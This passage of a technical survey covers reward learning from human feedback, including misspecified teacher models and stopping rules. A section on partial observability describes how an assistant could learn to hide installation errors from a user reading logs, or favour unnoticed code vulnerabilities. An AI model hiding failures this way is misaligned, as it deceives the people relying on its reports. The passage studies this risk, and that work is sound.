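for every pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour. The constants c₁ and c₂ cover the few lines of code needed to convert one program into another, and they do not depend on the person. The same reasoning applies to a perfectly rational planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

A sensible explanation of the forgetful owner has to reproduce the same behaviour and also identify which parts of it are mistakes, and this extra information probably makes it longer. Because of the constants, the proof doesn't establish that an absurd explanation is always the simplest. It does show that a sensible explanation can never be much simpler than the absurd ones, so the observer can't reliably find it by preferring simpler explanations. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back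 also adds almost nothing to the length of the program, although maximising the two rewards would produce opposite behaviour.

The coffee example has a small version of this problem. Changing the signs of both β_i and w_i leaves their product unchanged, so a teacher who tries to stay away from the laptop looks the same as one who wants to be near it but acts against that wish. Merker and colleagues exclude the second teacher by requiring every β_i to be zero or positive. The demonstrations provide no evidence for this assumption, though few people would object to it.

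### What the learner could assume instead

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions (assumptions about how a person's behaviour relates to what is good for them) and cannot get these from observation alone. Most work on reward learning already makes such assumptions. The Boltzmann model, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In practice, researchers have to decide which assumptions are credible enough to rely on.

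One option is to study people on tasks where the goal is already known. If the learner knows w_i, it can divide the product β_i·w_i by w_i to find how attentive the teacher is. Knox and colleagues did something similar when they taught people the rewards of a delivery game and then tested which model best predicted their preferences. To apply such results elsewhere, the learner has to assume that people pursue their own goals in the same way as goals a researcher has given them. This assumption may fail, because someone who is careful during a ten-minute game may be careless with their own laptop at the end of a long day.

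Another option is to ask people what they want. Their answers can add information that their movements do not contain, but answers are also behaviour that the learner has to interpret. An owner who dislikes the robot being near the vase and says so gives the same answer as an owner who likes it and lies. A learner that takes the answer at face value assumes that people know what they want and usually tell the truth. That is often more plausible than assuming that a busy person controlled every feature of a demonstration.

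General knowledge can also narrow the possibilities. The language model in ASQ supplies the common-sense belief that people do not want coffee near electronics. Beliefs like this make the absurd explanations unlikely from the start, but they describe people in general and can be wrong about a particular teacher.

These replies accept that learning requires assumptions, and they supply some. The theorem rules out only learning without assumptions, which few practical systems attempt. It matters in practice because a learner's wrong assumption may fit all the data perfectly, as it would if a robot mistook the forgetful owner for the indifferent one.

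### A teacher who sees only part of what happened

A teacher can pay full attention and still misjudge the robot's behaviour because some of it was hidden from them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study teachers who compare observations, such as logs or recordings, and must guess what happened. They assume the Boltzmann model of how people choose, noting that a learner cannot infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. They ask how much an ideal learner could learn if it also knew exactly what the teacher believes after each observation.

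Their answer uses two matrices:

- Γ has a row for each possible sequence of states and a column for each state. Each entry counts how often the sequence visits that state, with later visits discounted. If R lists the reward of every state, then G = ΓR lists the total reward of every sequence.
- B has a row for each possible observation and a column for each sequence. Each entry is the probability that the teacher gives to that sequence after making that observation. BG then lists how good each observation looks to the teacher, as an average over what might have happened.

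The teacher chooses between observations o and o′ according to how good they look:

$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')]\big)}.$$

Unlimited comparisons reveal these probabilities exactly, and therefore every difference between entries of BG. They do not reveal G itself. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every list G′ for which BG′ = 0, so adding such a list to G would not change any answer. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every list of totals that some reward function could produce. The learner only has to worry about lists that belong to both sets. Lang and colleagues prove that the teacher's answers determine G up to a constant and an element of

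$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

One of their simpler examples has only three actions, a, b and c, and each run consists of a single action. Γ is then the identity matrix, which means that every list of totals is possible. The teacher can recognize c but cannot tell a from b. Say the true rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and that whenever the teacher sees "a or b", they think a is 75% likely. Then

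$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel contains all multiples of (1, −3, 0), since 0.75·1 + 0.25·(−3) = 0. Adding (2, −6, 0) to the true rewards gives another reward function that fits every answer.

| Reward function | a | b | c | How "a or b" looks | How c looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Also fits the feedback | 2 | −6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

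A learner that settles on the second reward function will choose a, which is worth 0, instead of c, which is worth 1. In this case it would have done better to ignore the teacher's blind spot and value each action by how it looks. A learner that knows what the teacher believes can work out which reward functions remain possible, but not which of them to act on.

Lang and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which an assistant installs software and the user reads only the log. The assistant can use an ordinary command or one that hides error messages. A successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the ordinary command is better, averaging 2.5 compared with 2 for the command that hides errors.

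A successful installation produces the same log with either command. If the user then considers the two commands equally likely, the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward of 0 for success with the ordinary command and 20 for success with the hiding command would therefore fit equally well. With these rewards, the ordinary command averages −2.5 and the hiding command averages 7, so the assistant would learn to hide errors even though it had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

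### When the ambiguity disappears

Sometimes a learner can work out the value of something the teacher cannot see. In another example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs one package and then tries to install a second. The ordinary command reports only failures, so a successful second installation leaves the same log as giving up after the first. B cannot distinguish these two runs, but the total reward of a run is a sum over its states, and the teacher can recognize other runs that contain the same states. The value of giving up after the first package equals

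(install the first package, then fail visibly) − (fail visibly at once) + (give up at once).

Suppose that giving up after the first package is worth 1. If the teacher thinks a silent success is 40% likely given the ambiguous log, and values that log at 3, then the silent success must be worth 6, because 0.6·1 + 0.4·6 = 3. The teacher's answers reveal all three values only up to a common constant, but adding the same constant to each value keeps the equation true. Here ker B contains nonzero elements, but none of them are in im Γ.

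Timing can have a similar effect. Lang and colleagues describe a case where two hidden states look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. After a short gap in the observations, the teacher might think one of the states 80% likely, and after a longer gap only 50% likely. The feedback then depends on two different averages of the same two rewards, so the learner can calculate both rewards. This requires the teacher to know how long each state usually lasts, and the learner to know that the teacher knows this.

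Lang and colleagues compared two learners in four versions of the software examples, using simulated users. The learner that assumed the user could see everything never found the best policy, while the one that had a correct model of the user's beliefs found it in three of the four versions. Some ambiguity remained in the version where the second learner failed and in one where it succeeded, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

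They also prove that if B leaves no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred totals. The bound on those errors grows as B gets closer to leaving ambiguity, so how small they are guaranteed to be depends on the environment. Specifying B for a real person would be very difficult, because a log may have thousands of lines and nobody reading it assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events.

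Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features. In one of their examples, a person rates four code samples, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample contains a vulnerability, but the person misses it. Because the person believes none of the samples has a vulnerability, the ratings contain no information about the weight the person gives to vulnerabilities. A reward function that favours vulnerable code would fit the ratings as well as the true one.

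A fifth sample with a vulnerability the person notices resolves the ambiguity. If they rate plain valid code at 3 and valid code with a noticeable vulnerability at −2, the weight on vulnerabilities is −5. The learner can then apply this weight to vulnerabilities the person would miss. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the learner can write the true features of every possible run as a weighted sum of the features the person believes they saw in each observation. Knowing how the weights are related can also replace a missing observation.

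The learner still must know that the person noticed one vulnerability and missed the other. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting the learner use a richer model of the person's beliefs. Such a model "covers" the true one if it can reproduce every combination of real value and feedback that the true model allows. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the learner will infer the right values without knowing exactly what the person believes.

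A covering model can leave more ambiguity than the true model but never less, so a learner that allows for more possible beliefs may need more varied feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, because these may already contain most of the concepts people use. They have not tested this. The person's ratings alone could not confirm that a model covers their beliefs, because the ratings reflect how good the code looks to them, not how good it is.

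## Can more feedback make the learner confident and wrong?

More feedback can make a learner confident and wrong if its model of the teacher is wrong. Under this misspecification, the posterior can narrow as it would with a correct model, but around a reward function that is not the teacher's. Ambiguity instead leaves the posterior spread over several reward functions, however many answers arrive. High entropy is therefore a sign of ambiguity, but low entropy does not rule out misspecification.

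### What a wrong model converges to

Suppose a robot keeps offering a teacher the same two options. It considers two reward functions equally likely: A, under which the teacher would pick option 1 in 80% of answers, and B, under which they would pick it in 30%. The teacher actually picks it in 60%. After 100 typical answers, the odds in favour of A are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40} \approx 6{,}200 \text{ to } 1,$$

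and the entropy has dropped from 1 bit to about 0.002 bits.

B may still be the true reward. Suppose option 1 always appears on the left, and in three answers out of seven the teacher presses the left button without looking. In the other four they pick it 30% of the time, as B predicts, so they pick option 1 in 60% of all answers. Because the robot's model does not include this habit, A's prediction of 80% fits the answers better than B's 30%.

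Collecting more answers makes things worse. After 100 answers, there is still about a one in four chance that the odds favour B by luck. After 1,000 answers, that chance is about 0.5%, and the typical odds are roughly 10³⁸ to 1 in favour of A.

In the long run, the posterior favours the reward function R with the highest average log probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid R)\big],$$

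where the average is over the answers the teacher really gives. In the example this is −1.12 bits for A and −1.25 bits for B, and the small difference adds up with every answer. If the model of the teacher is right, no reward function scores higher than the true one. If the model is wrong, the winner is whichever reward function predicts the answers best. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the best predictors, and it can stay spread among them if several are tied.

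Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that, for a continuous range of hypotheses, the posterior also takes the shape of a narrowing bell curve. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) sets out the conditions they needed, several of which concern smoothness. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the smoothness conditions with concavity of the log-likelihood and log-prior. The log-likelihood is concave for Bradley–Terry comparisons with a linear reward.

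Some errors in the model do little harm. If the robot shuffled the two options, the careless presses would fall on both equally often. The teacher would then pick option 1 in about 39% of answers, and the odds would move towards B.

### Expecting too few mistakes

Suppose the owner of the room has the hasty weights and β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 10. The robot asks 100 times about the carpet and the vase, and the owner picks the carpet about 75 times. At β = 10, a hasty owner would pick the vase only once in 73,000 answers, while a careful owner, for whom the two routes are closer in value, would pick it once in 56. The 25 answers for the vase therefore raise the odds in favour of the careful weights to about 10⁷⁷ to 1, and the robot takes the long way, with a regret of 1.76. With the right β, the same 100 answers would have favoured the hasty weights by about 160 to 1.

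Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Underestimating β is usually safer. If a careful owner has β = 1 and the robot assumes 0.1, 100 typical answers about the same two routes favour the hasty weights by only 1.8 to 1. The robot still becomes more confident in the wrong weights, but so slowly that other feedback could easily correct it.

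Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing β too low rather than too high, partly because they claim that when the teacher never errs, the true reward is always a maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever β the learner assumes. The claim is too strong, and its proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. A careful owner who never errs always prefers the carpet to the vase, but for any positive, finite β the hasty weights make that answer more likely than the careful weights do. The paper's simulations on 10-by-10 grids of coloured tiles support the recommendation better. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that knew the true β when the teacher was noisier than assumed, but about as well when the teacher was more reliable.

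A wrong β also affects which questions the learner asks. In the same grids, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a reliable teacher, but comparisons were more informative from an unreliable one. A teacher with a low β often demonstrates something uninformative, whereas a comparison can limit the teacher to two options that matter. A learner that overestimates the reliability of demonstrations may therefore keep requesting them when comparisons would be more informative.

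### Misjudging which options the teacher considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to introduce errors about the choice set, the options the teacher chose from.

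In the room, suppose the careful owner doesn't know about the long way and so demonstrates the carpet route. If the robot assumes the owner knew all three routes, it concludes that the carpet route is the best, which is true only for the hasty weights. The result is worse if the robot also doesn't know about the vase route. Its only conclusion is then that the owner prefers the carpet route to the long way, when the careful owner would rank them the other way round.

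Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. They drew random choice sets for a simulated teacher and a robot, with six pairs per grid for each kind of error. The teacher demonstrated the best option in its own set. They measured regret against a robot that knew the teacher's choice set, so a negative number means the error helped. For scale, reaching the goal was worth 2.

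| The robot's choice set, compared with the teacher's | Does the teacher's set include the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks some options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Has extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Lacks some and has others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Has extra options | No | 0.23 |
| Lacks some and has others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour much. A few cases of very high regret account for the result in the last row, where the maximum was 24.7. That row is the only one where the teacher's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, as in the example with the carpet and the long way.

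The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the teacher's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the teacher would make the same choice from either set. Real errors are unlikely to balance this way. When they simulated a teacher who considered only paths ending at the goal, the robot's regret was 0.67, even though its posterior was wider than it should have been. They suggest giving the robot a generous choice set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely.

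### Teaching or just doing the task

A person who knows that a robot is watching may behave differently to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is just trying to get somewhere, walks on the grass and the pavement equally often. A "pedagogic" person always walks on the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed.

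Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. That probability falls to one third if the robot assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes they are teaching. So when grass is allowed and the person is literal, a robot that assumes teaching has a 50% chance of becoming certain, after one demonstration, that grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake, treating a teacher as a literal person, only makes the robot learn too little.

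Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Writing that payoff as U(person, robot), we get

$$U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pedagogic}).$$

The first inequality holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. The second holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking literal behaviour for teaching. When the person is teaching, though, the pedagogic robot should do at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that person.

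They tested this on existing data from 60 people who had moved through a small grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some were told only to score points. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only scoring points than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant.

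One reason is that not everyone teaches the way the pedagogic model assumes. That model fit better than the literal one for only 70.0% of the teaching group, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the literal group. In a simulation with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, since a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one.

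### When is a wrong model good enough?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give an exact condition for learning from unlimited demonstrations. Let f be the learner's model, which turns a reward function into the behaviour it predicts, and let g describe how teachers really behave. Let d measure the distance between two reward functions: 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If f leaves no ambiguity about the ranking, the learner's error is guaranteed to stay within ε exactly when

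$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad\text{with}\quad d(R, t(R)) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } R.$$

In other words, each teacher must behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function t(R) close to their own.

A teacher whose β is half what the learner assumes passes this test, because they behave as the model predicts for a reward half as large, which ranks every policy the same way. Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that any wrong β is harmless in this sense. Their result is compatible with the warnings of Ghosal and colleagues because it assumes unlimited demonstrations and allows rewards of any size. The robot in the room could use only weights of length one. If it could have shrunk the hasty weights to a tenth of their length, they would have predicted the owner's 75% exactly. Shrunken careful weights would have fitted just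 as well, so the robot would have been undecided instead of wrong, and comparisons with the long way would have shown which weights were right.

Other errors can do much more harm, even when they are small. An unreliable owner might pick the better of two routes 50.5% of the time. An owner with the opposite preference would pick it 49.5% of the time, so a habit that shifts choices by one percentage point can make the first owner look like the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, for this reason, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can tolerate every small error in the predicted behaviour.

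They also prove that a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor has no guarantee of getting within a distance of 0.5 of the true reward function, because potential shaping cancels out only if the discount factor is right. A learner that assumes 0.99 has no evidence against a reward function that gives one carpet square a potential of 1,000. If the true factor is 0.98, that potential leaves a net bonus of 10, which outweighs the penalty for any route in the room. Slightly wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through S′-redistribution.

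These are worst-case results. The counterexamples need unusual rewards, which the room's three weights cannot express. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may help, as long as the true reward is still among them.

### Improving the model of the teacher

One response is to measure β instead of assuming it. Ghosal and colleagues first tell the teacher which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most likely. They then use that β to learn an unknown reward. With five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, the learner did about as well as one that knew the true β.

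The method can also help when the teacher's mistakes are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments of an experience. Normalized regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from the biased demonstrations, although it doesn't describe the biases themselves.

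Fitting β did not help with teachers who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When this optimism was extreme, no combination of reward function and β could explain the behaviour well. When teachers were extremely short-sighted, the model fitted well, but about equally well for every reward function, so the learner could not tell which was true.

A small sample of seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, with time pressure and a slippery marker. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, most clearly, learning when the robot chose the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

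A model that predicts behaviour better doesn't always infer the reward better. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixed model that predicted the teaching group much better, its inferences did not improve. They also construct a case with two rewards and three possible behaviours, where one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, yet gives the true rewards a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). (The proof as printed has an exponent one too high, which would reverse the result.)

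The result in their example is partly due to a wrong prior, since the second reward generates six of the nine observations but the learner considers both rewards equally likely. The same problem can occur with a correct prior. Suppose one model is wrong about how often people pause, but by the same factor for every reward. Its predictions are less accurate, but its inference about the reward is unaffected. A second model that predicts pauses perfectly but is wrong about which routes go with which reward may predict better overall and still infer the reward less accurately.

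### Noticing that nothing fits

In the example with A and B, the learner did not use the evidence that neither fit the teacher's answers. If A were true, the chance of the teacher picking option 1 at most 60 times in 100 would be less than 1 in 100,000. If B were true, the chance of 60 or more would be even smaller. The posterior only compares A with B, so the learner can be almost certain of A even though A predicts the answers badly.

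In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should also estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person did. The robot uses this estimate, which they call situational confidence, to decide how much to learn from each input. If someone pushes a robot arm for a reason that none of its features can express, low confidence should keep the robot from explaining the push with a hypothesis that doesn't fit. They demonstrated the method on a seven-joint arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. Freedman and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for choice sets, in which the robot falls back on a safe default policy if the teacher does something its model rules out.

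Letting the learner adjust β as well can hide the poor fit that would have warned of a problem. With a less reliable teacher, reward A predicts that option 1 is picked exactly 60% of the time, which fits the answers perfectly. Reward B can predict at most 50%, which happens when the teacher answers at random. If each reward is given its best-fitting β, 100 answers favour A by only about 7.5 to 1. The learner is less overconfident than before, but further answers will still push it towards A.

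A test of fit can't detect that the robot's model of a teacher is wrong if the teacher behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone else. The careful owner who has never heard of the long way always crosses the carpet, just as a hasty owner who knows all three routes would. To tell them apart, the robot would need other evidence, such as the owner's answer when asked whether they know about the long way.

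### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's answers fit the model instead of fitting the model to people. They taught participants the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of clips. They steered some groups towards judging clips by partial return, the reward collected in the clip, and others towards regret, how far the decisions fell short of the best ones.

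The researchers tried three approaches. The first was to display each clip's partial return or regret, which is possible only if the true reward is already known. The second was to train people to calculate one of the two. The third was to change the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In the table, "yes" in the third column means a statistically significant shift towards the target model. The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, without a significance test.

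| Method | Target | Closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the figure | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, answering in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, answering in another | Regret | No | Yes |
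| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The groups that saw the figures had about 40 people each, while the others had nine or ten. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Those participants reported more trouble concentrating than the ones trained on partial return. In the second game, the regret model fit untrained people's answers better than the partial return model fit the answers of people trained to follow it. It may therefore be easier to choose a model that people already follow than to train them to follow another.

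Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels led to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would consider where each path ended. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the regret model.

Training people to judge by partial return brought their answers closer to the learner's model, but the learned reward got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability, since partial return can leave the reward ambiguous even when people follow the model exactly.

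## How can a system decide that it has had enough feedback?

A learner never sees the true reward function, so it cannot measure its own regret. To decide when to stop asking, it has to rely on something it can observe or calculate, such as whether its policy is still changing, how spread out its posterior is, or how well its policy would perform under each reward function that is still plausible. In experiments with demonstrations, stopping when regret is probably small has been the most reliable approach. With comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, that rule and the alternatives all scored badly.

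### Five stopping rules

Each of the following rules tells the robot when to declare that it has had enough.

- Convergence rule: after each demonstration, the robot works out the best policy for its most probable reward function. It stops when this policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row.
- Held-out rule: the robot sets aside every i-th demonstration and learns from the rest. It stops when its policy picks the teacher's action in every state it has set aside.
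- Entropy rule: the robot stops when the entropy of its posterior falls below a threshold.
- Information-gain rule: before each question, the robot subtracts the question's cost from its information gain. It stops when the result is negative for every available question.
- Regret rule: the robot stops when it is, say, 95% sure that the regret of its policy is below a limit chosen by the user.

Trinh and colleagues proposed the regret rule and adapted the convergence and held-out rules from supervised learning for comparison. They point out that a policy may stop changing only because successive demonstrations give much the same information. An owner who shows the robot the same route three times would satisfy the convergence rule with p = 3, whatever else the robot still has to learn.

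The held-out rule holds back demonstrations that the robot could have learned from, and it requires an exact match. If a teacher makes mistakes in 10% of demonstrations, a set of ten held-out demonstrations has only a 35% chance of being free of mistakes. The other 65% of the time, a robot that has learned the right policy will fail the test. It will also fail if the teacher and the robot choose different actions that are equally good.

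### Weighing information against cost

The information-gain rule comes from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. If c(Q) is the cost of question Q, the robot stops when

$$\max_Q \big[\, I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\big] < 0.$$

The cost of a question might depend on how long it takes to answer or how many similar ones the teacher has already seen. It has to be in bits, so somebody must decide how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth.

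The paper includes a theorem that this is the best time to stop, in expectation. The proof relies on the fact that a list of questions cannot yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked now. If each question's cost exceeds the information it would yield, the same is true of the whole list. This argument is correct for a list fixed in advance, but a robot can also decide after each answer whether to continue.

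If the learner gives reward function A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and the teacher is right 90% of the time, the first question yields 0.21 bits on average. With a penalty of 0.22 bits per question, the learner stops under the rule. If it instead asks the first question, and asks a second only when the answer favours B, the first question produces an average net loss of 0.01 bits. There is an 18% chance that the answer favours B, and the second question then yields 0.53 bits on average for the same penalty. This plan has an average net gain of about 0.05 bits, so stopping was premature. The rule cannot make the learner continue when it should stop, because whenever the rule lets it continue, asking one more question and then stopping is worth at least as much as stopping now.

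The researchers tested the rule with simulated teachers in four tasks (the linear system, the driving simulator, the tossing robot and the Fetch arm). They gave a lower cost to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret, and they added a constant to every cost. To set the constant, they simulated 100 users and found when the match between learned and true weights levelled off, meaning it stayed within a band of 0.02 over three successive questions. They chose the constant that would, on average, stop the learner at that point. With 100 new simulated users, the learner stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The results were similar when all questions had the same cost.

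This is evidence that the rule works as designed, but not that the robot is ready to act. The match between learned and true weights can level off while it is still poor, and the tuning would count that as a good time to stop. The tuning also requires the true weights, which are available in simulation but not from a real teacher.

### Bounding regret without knowing the reward

The user's limit applies to normalized regret, which is the robot's regret divided by that of a policy that acts at random:

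$$\text{regret}(\pi, w) = \frac{V^*_w - V^{\pi}_w}{V^*_w - V^{\text{rand}}_w}.$$

Here V*_w is the expected total reward of the best policy under weights w, V^π_w is that of the robot's policy, and V^rand_w is that of the random policy. Adding a constant to every total does not change the result, because the constant cancels out. A limit of 0.3 means the robot's expected total reward may fall short of the best policy's by at most 30% of the random policy's shortfall.

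The robot does not know the true weights, so it evaluates this formula for every set of weights it considers plausible. The results form a probability distribution over its policy's regret. The α-value-at-risk (α-VaR) of this distribution is the smallest number that regret stays at or below with probability α. If the 0.95-VaR is 0.2, the robot is 95% sure that its regret is no more than 0.2.

The procedure after each demonstration is as follows:

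1. Update the posterior and draw n reward functions from it. Trinh and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders among reward functions and visits the more probable ones more often.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward function. This is the policy the robot would use.
3. Calculate the normalized regret of this policy under each of the n reward functions.
4. Sort the n results and use one of the highest as an upper bound on the VaR. Stop if the bound is no higher than the user's limit.

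Suppose n = 100 and α = 0.95. The obvious choice in the last step is the 95th smallest regret, but a different hundred samples would have given a different number. The robot needs a sorted value that is very likely to be above the true VaR. The j-th smallest is above it if at most j − 1 of the samples fall below it. Each sample falls below it with probability 0.95, so the chance is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.95^{\,i}\; 0.05^{\,100-i}.$$

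| Position in the sorted list | Chance that this value is above the true VaR |
|---|---|
| 95th | 38% |
| 97th | 74% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |
| 100th | 99.4% |

The 99th is the first to reach 95%, so the robot uses the second-highest regret in its sample. It may therefore stop only if its regret exceeds the limit under at most one of the 100 reward functions. (A formula in the paper's text gives the 98th, but the derivation and pseudocode both lead to the 99th.)

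Suppose the robot in the room plans to take the long way, and 97 of its 100 samples are the careful weights and three are the hasty weights. The long way has no regret under the careful weights and a normalized regret of 1.83 under the hasty ones. The 95th smallest regret is 0, but the 99th is 1.83, so the robot asks for another demonstration.

More samples make the bound less cautious. With 1,000, the robot can use the 962nd value instead of the 990th. With fewer than 59, even the highest value isn't high enough to give 95% confidence. The calculation assumes independent samples, but neighbouring samples from a Markov chain tend to be similar, so 100 of them may give less information than 100 independent ones.

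Trinh and colleagues checked the bound in random 5-by-5 grids with four features. After one or two demonstrations, the bound was high, as it should be when the robot knows little. After five or six, it was close to zero, and in almost all of the grids it was above the true regret.

### Beating a baseline

Sometimes a robot already has a policy that is safe but not very good, and the user only wants to know whether the new one is better. Trinh and colleagues offer a second version of the rule for this case. It measures the improvement over the baseline policy:

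$$\text{improvement}(\pi, w) = \frac{V^{\pi}_w - V^{\text{base}}_w}{|V^{\text{base}}_w|}.$$

(The printed formula lacks the absolute value, so it would make gains look like losses whenever the baseline's total is negative, as it is for every route in the room.) The robot now needs a lower bound, so with 100 samples it takes the second-lowest improvement and stops if this is above the user's target.

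The two versions can disagree because a robot can be sure of improving on its default without being sure of doing well. Suppose the robot is undecided between the careful and hasty weights, walks past the vase by default, and is considering the carpet route. The carpet route is 9% better than the vase route for a careful owner and 15% better for a hasty one. If the user asked for a 5% improvement, the robot can stop. But the carpet route has a normalized regret of 1.06 if the owner is careful, so under the regret rule the robot would keep asking.

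The percentage improvement depends on where the reward scale puts zero, but normalized regret does not. Adding 4 to every route's total reward would leave the careful owner's preferences unchanged but raise the improvement from 9% to 83%. So a target of "20% better" is meaningful only if zero reward means something to the user.

### Tests with demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues compared the regret, convergence and held-out rules in four simulated domains. Two had a finite number of states: a grid with four kinds of cell, and a driving task on a looping road with traffic. The other two were continuous: landing a spacecraft on the moon, and guiding a robot smoothly to a goal past a pit of lava. Each demonstration was an optimal action from a random state in the finite domains, and an optimal trajectory in the continuous ones. The robot had to be 95% confident, and the limits on regret ranged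 from 0.1 to 0.5.

They scored the rules with F1, a measure that combines two kinds of mistake. A true positive (TP) is a stop when regret is within the limit, a false positive (FP) is a stop when it is not, and a false negative (FN) is a failure to stop when it is. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12 (FP + FN)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect rule. F1 treats both mistakes as equally serious. A rule with 90 correct stops and 10 premature ones scores 0.95, and so does a rule with 90 correct stops and 10 missed ones, although the first would send ten robots out with a bad policy and the second would only waste some teachers' time.

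In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule had F1 scores close to 1 at every limit and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The convergence rule used slightly fewer than the regret rule (a median difference of 12%), but its F1 scores were much lower. In the continuous domains, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Overall, the regret rule's F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not the held-out rule's, so its main advantage over the held-out rule was that it stopped sooner.

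The baseline version scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for target improvements of 20%, 40% and 60%. Higher targets lowered its scores in the grid and driving tasks because the robot more often failed to detect that it had already met the target.

Trinh and colleagues also let the robot request a demonstration in the state where its VaR bound on raw regret was highest. In the two domains with a finite number of states, this reduced the share of states the teacher had to demonstrate by about 13% without making the stopping decision less accurate.

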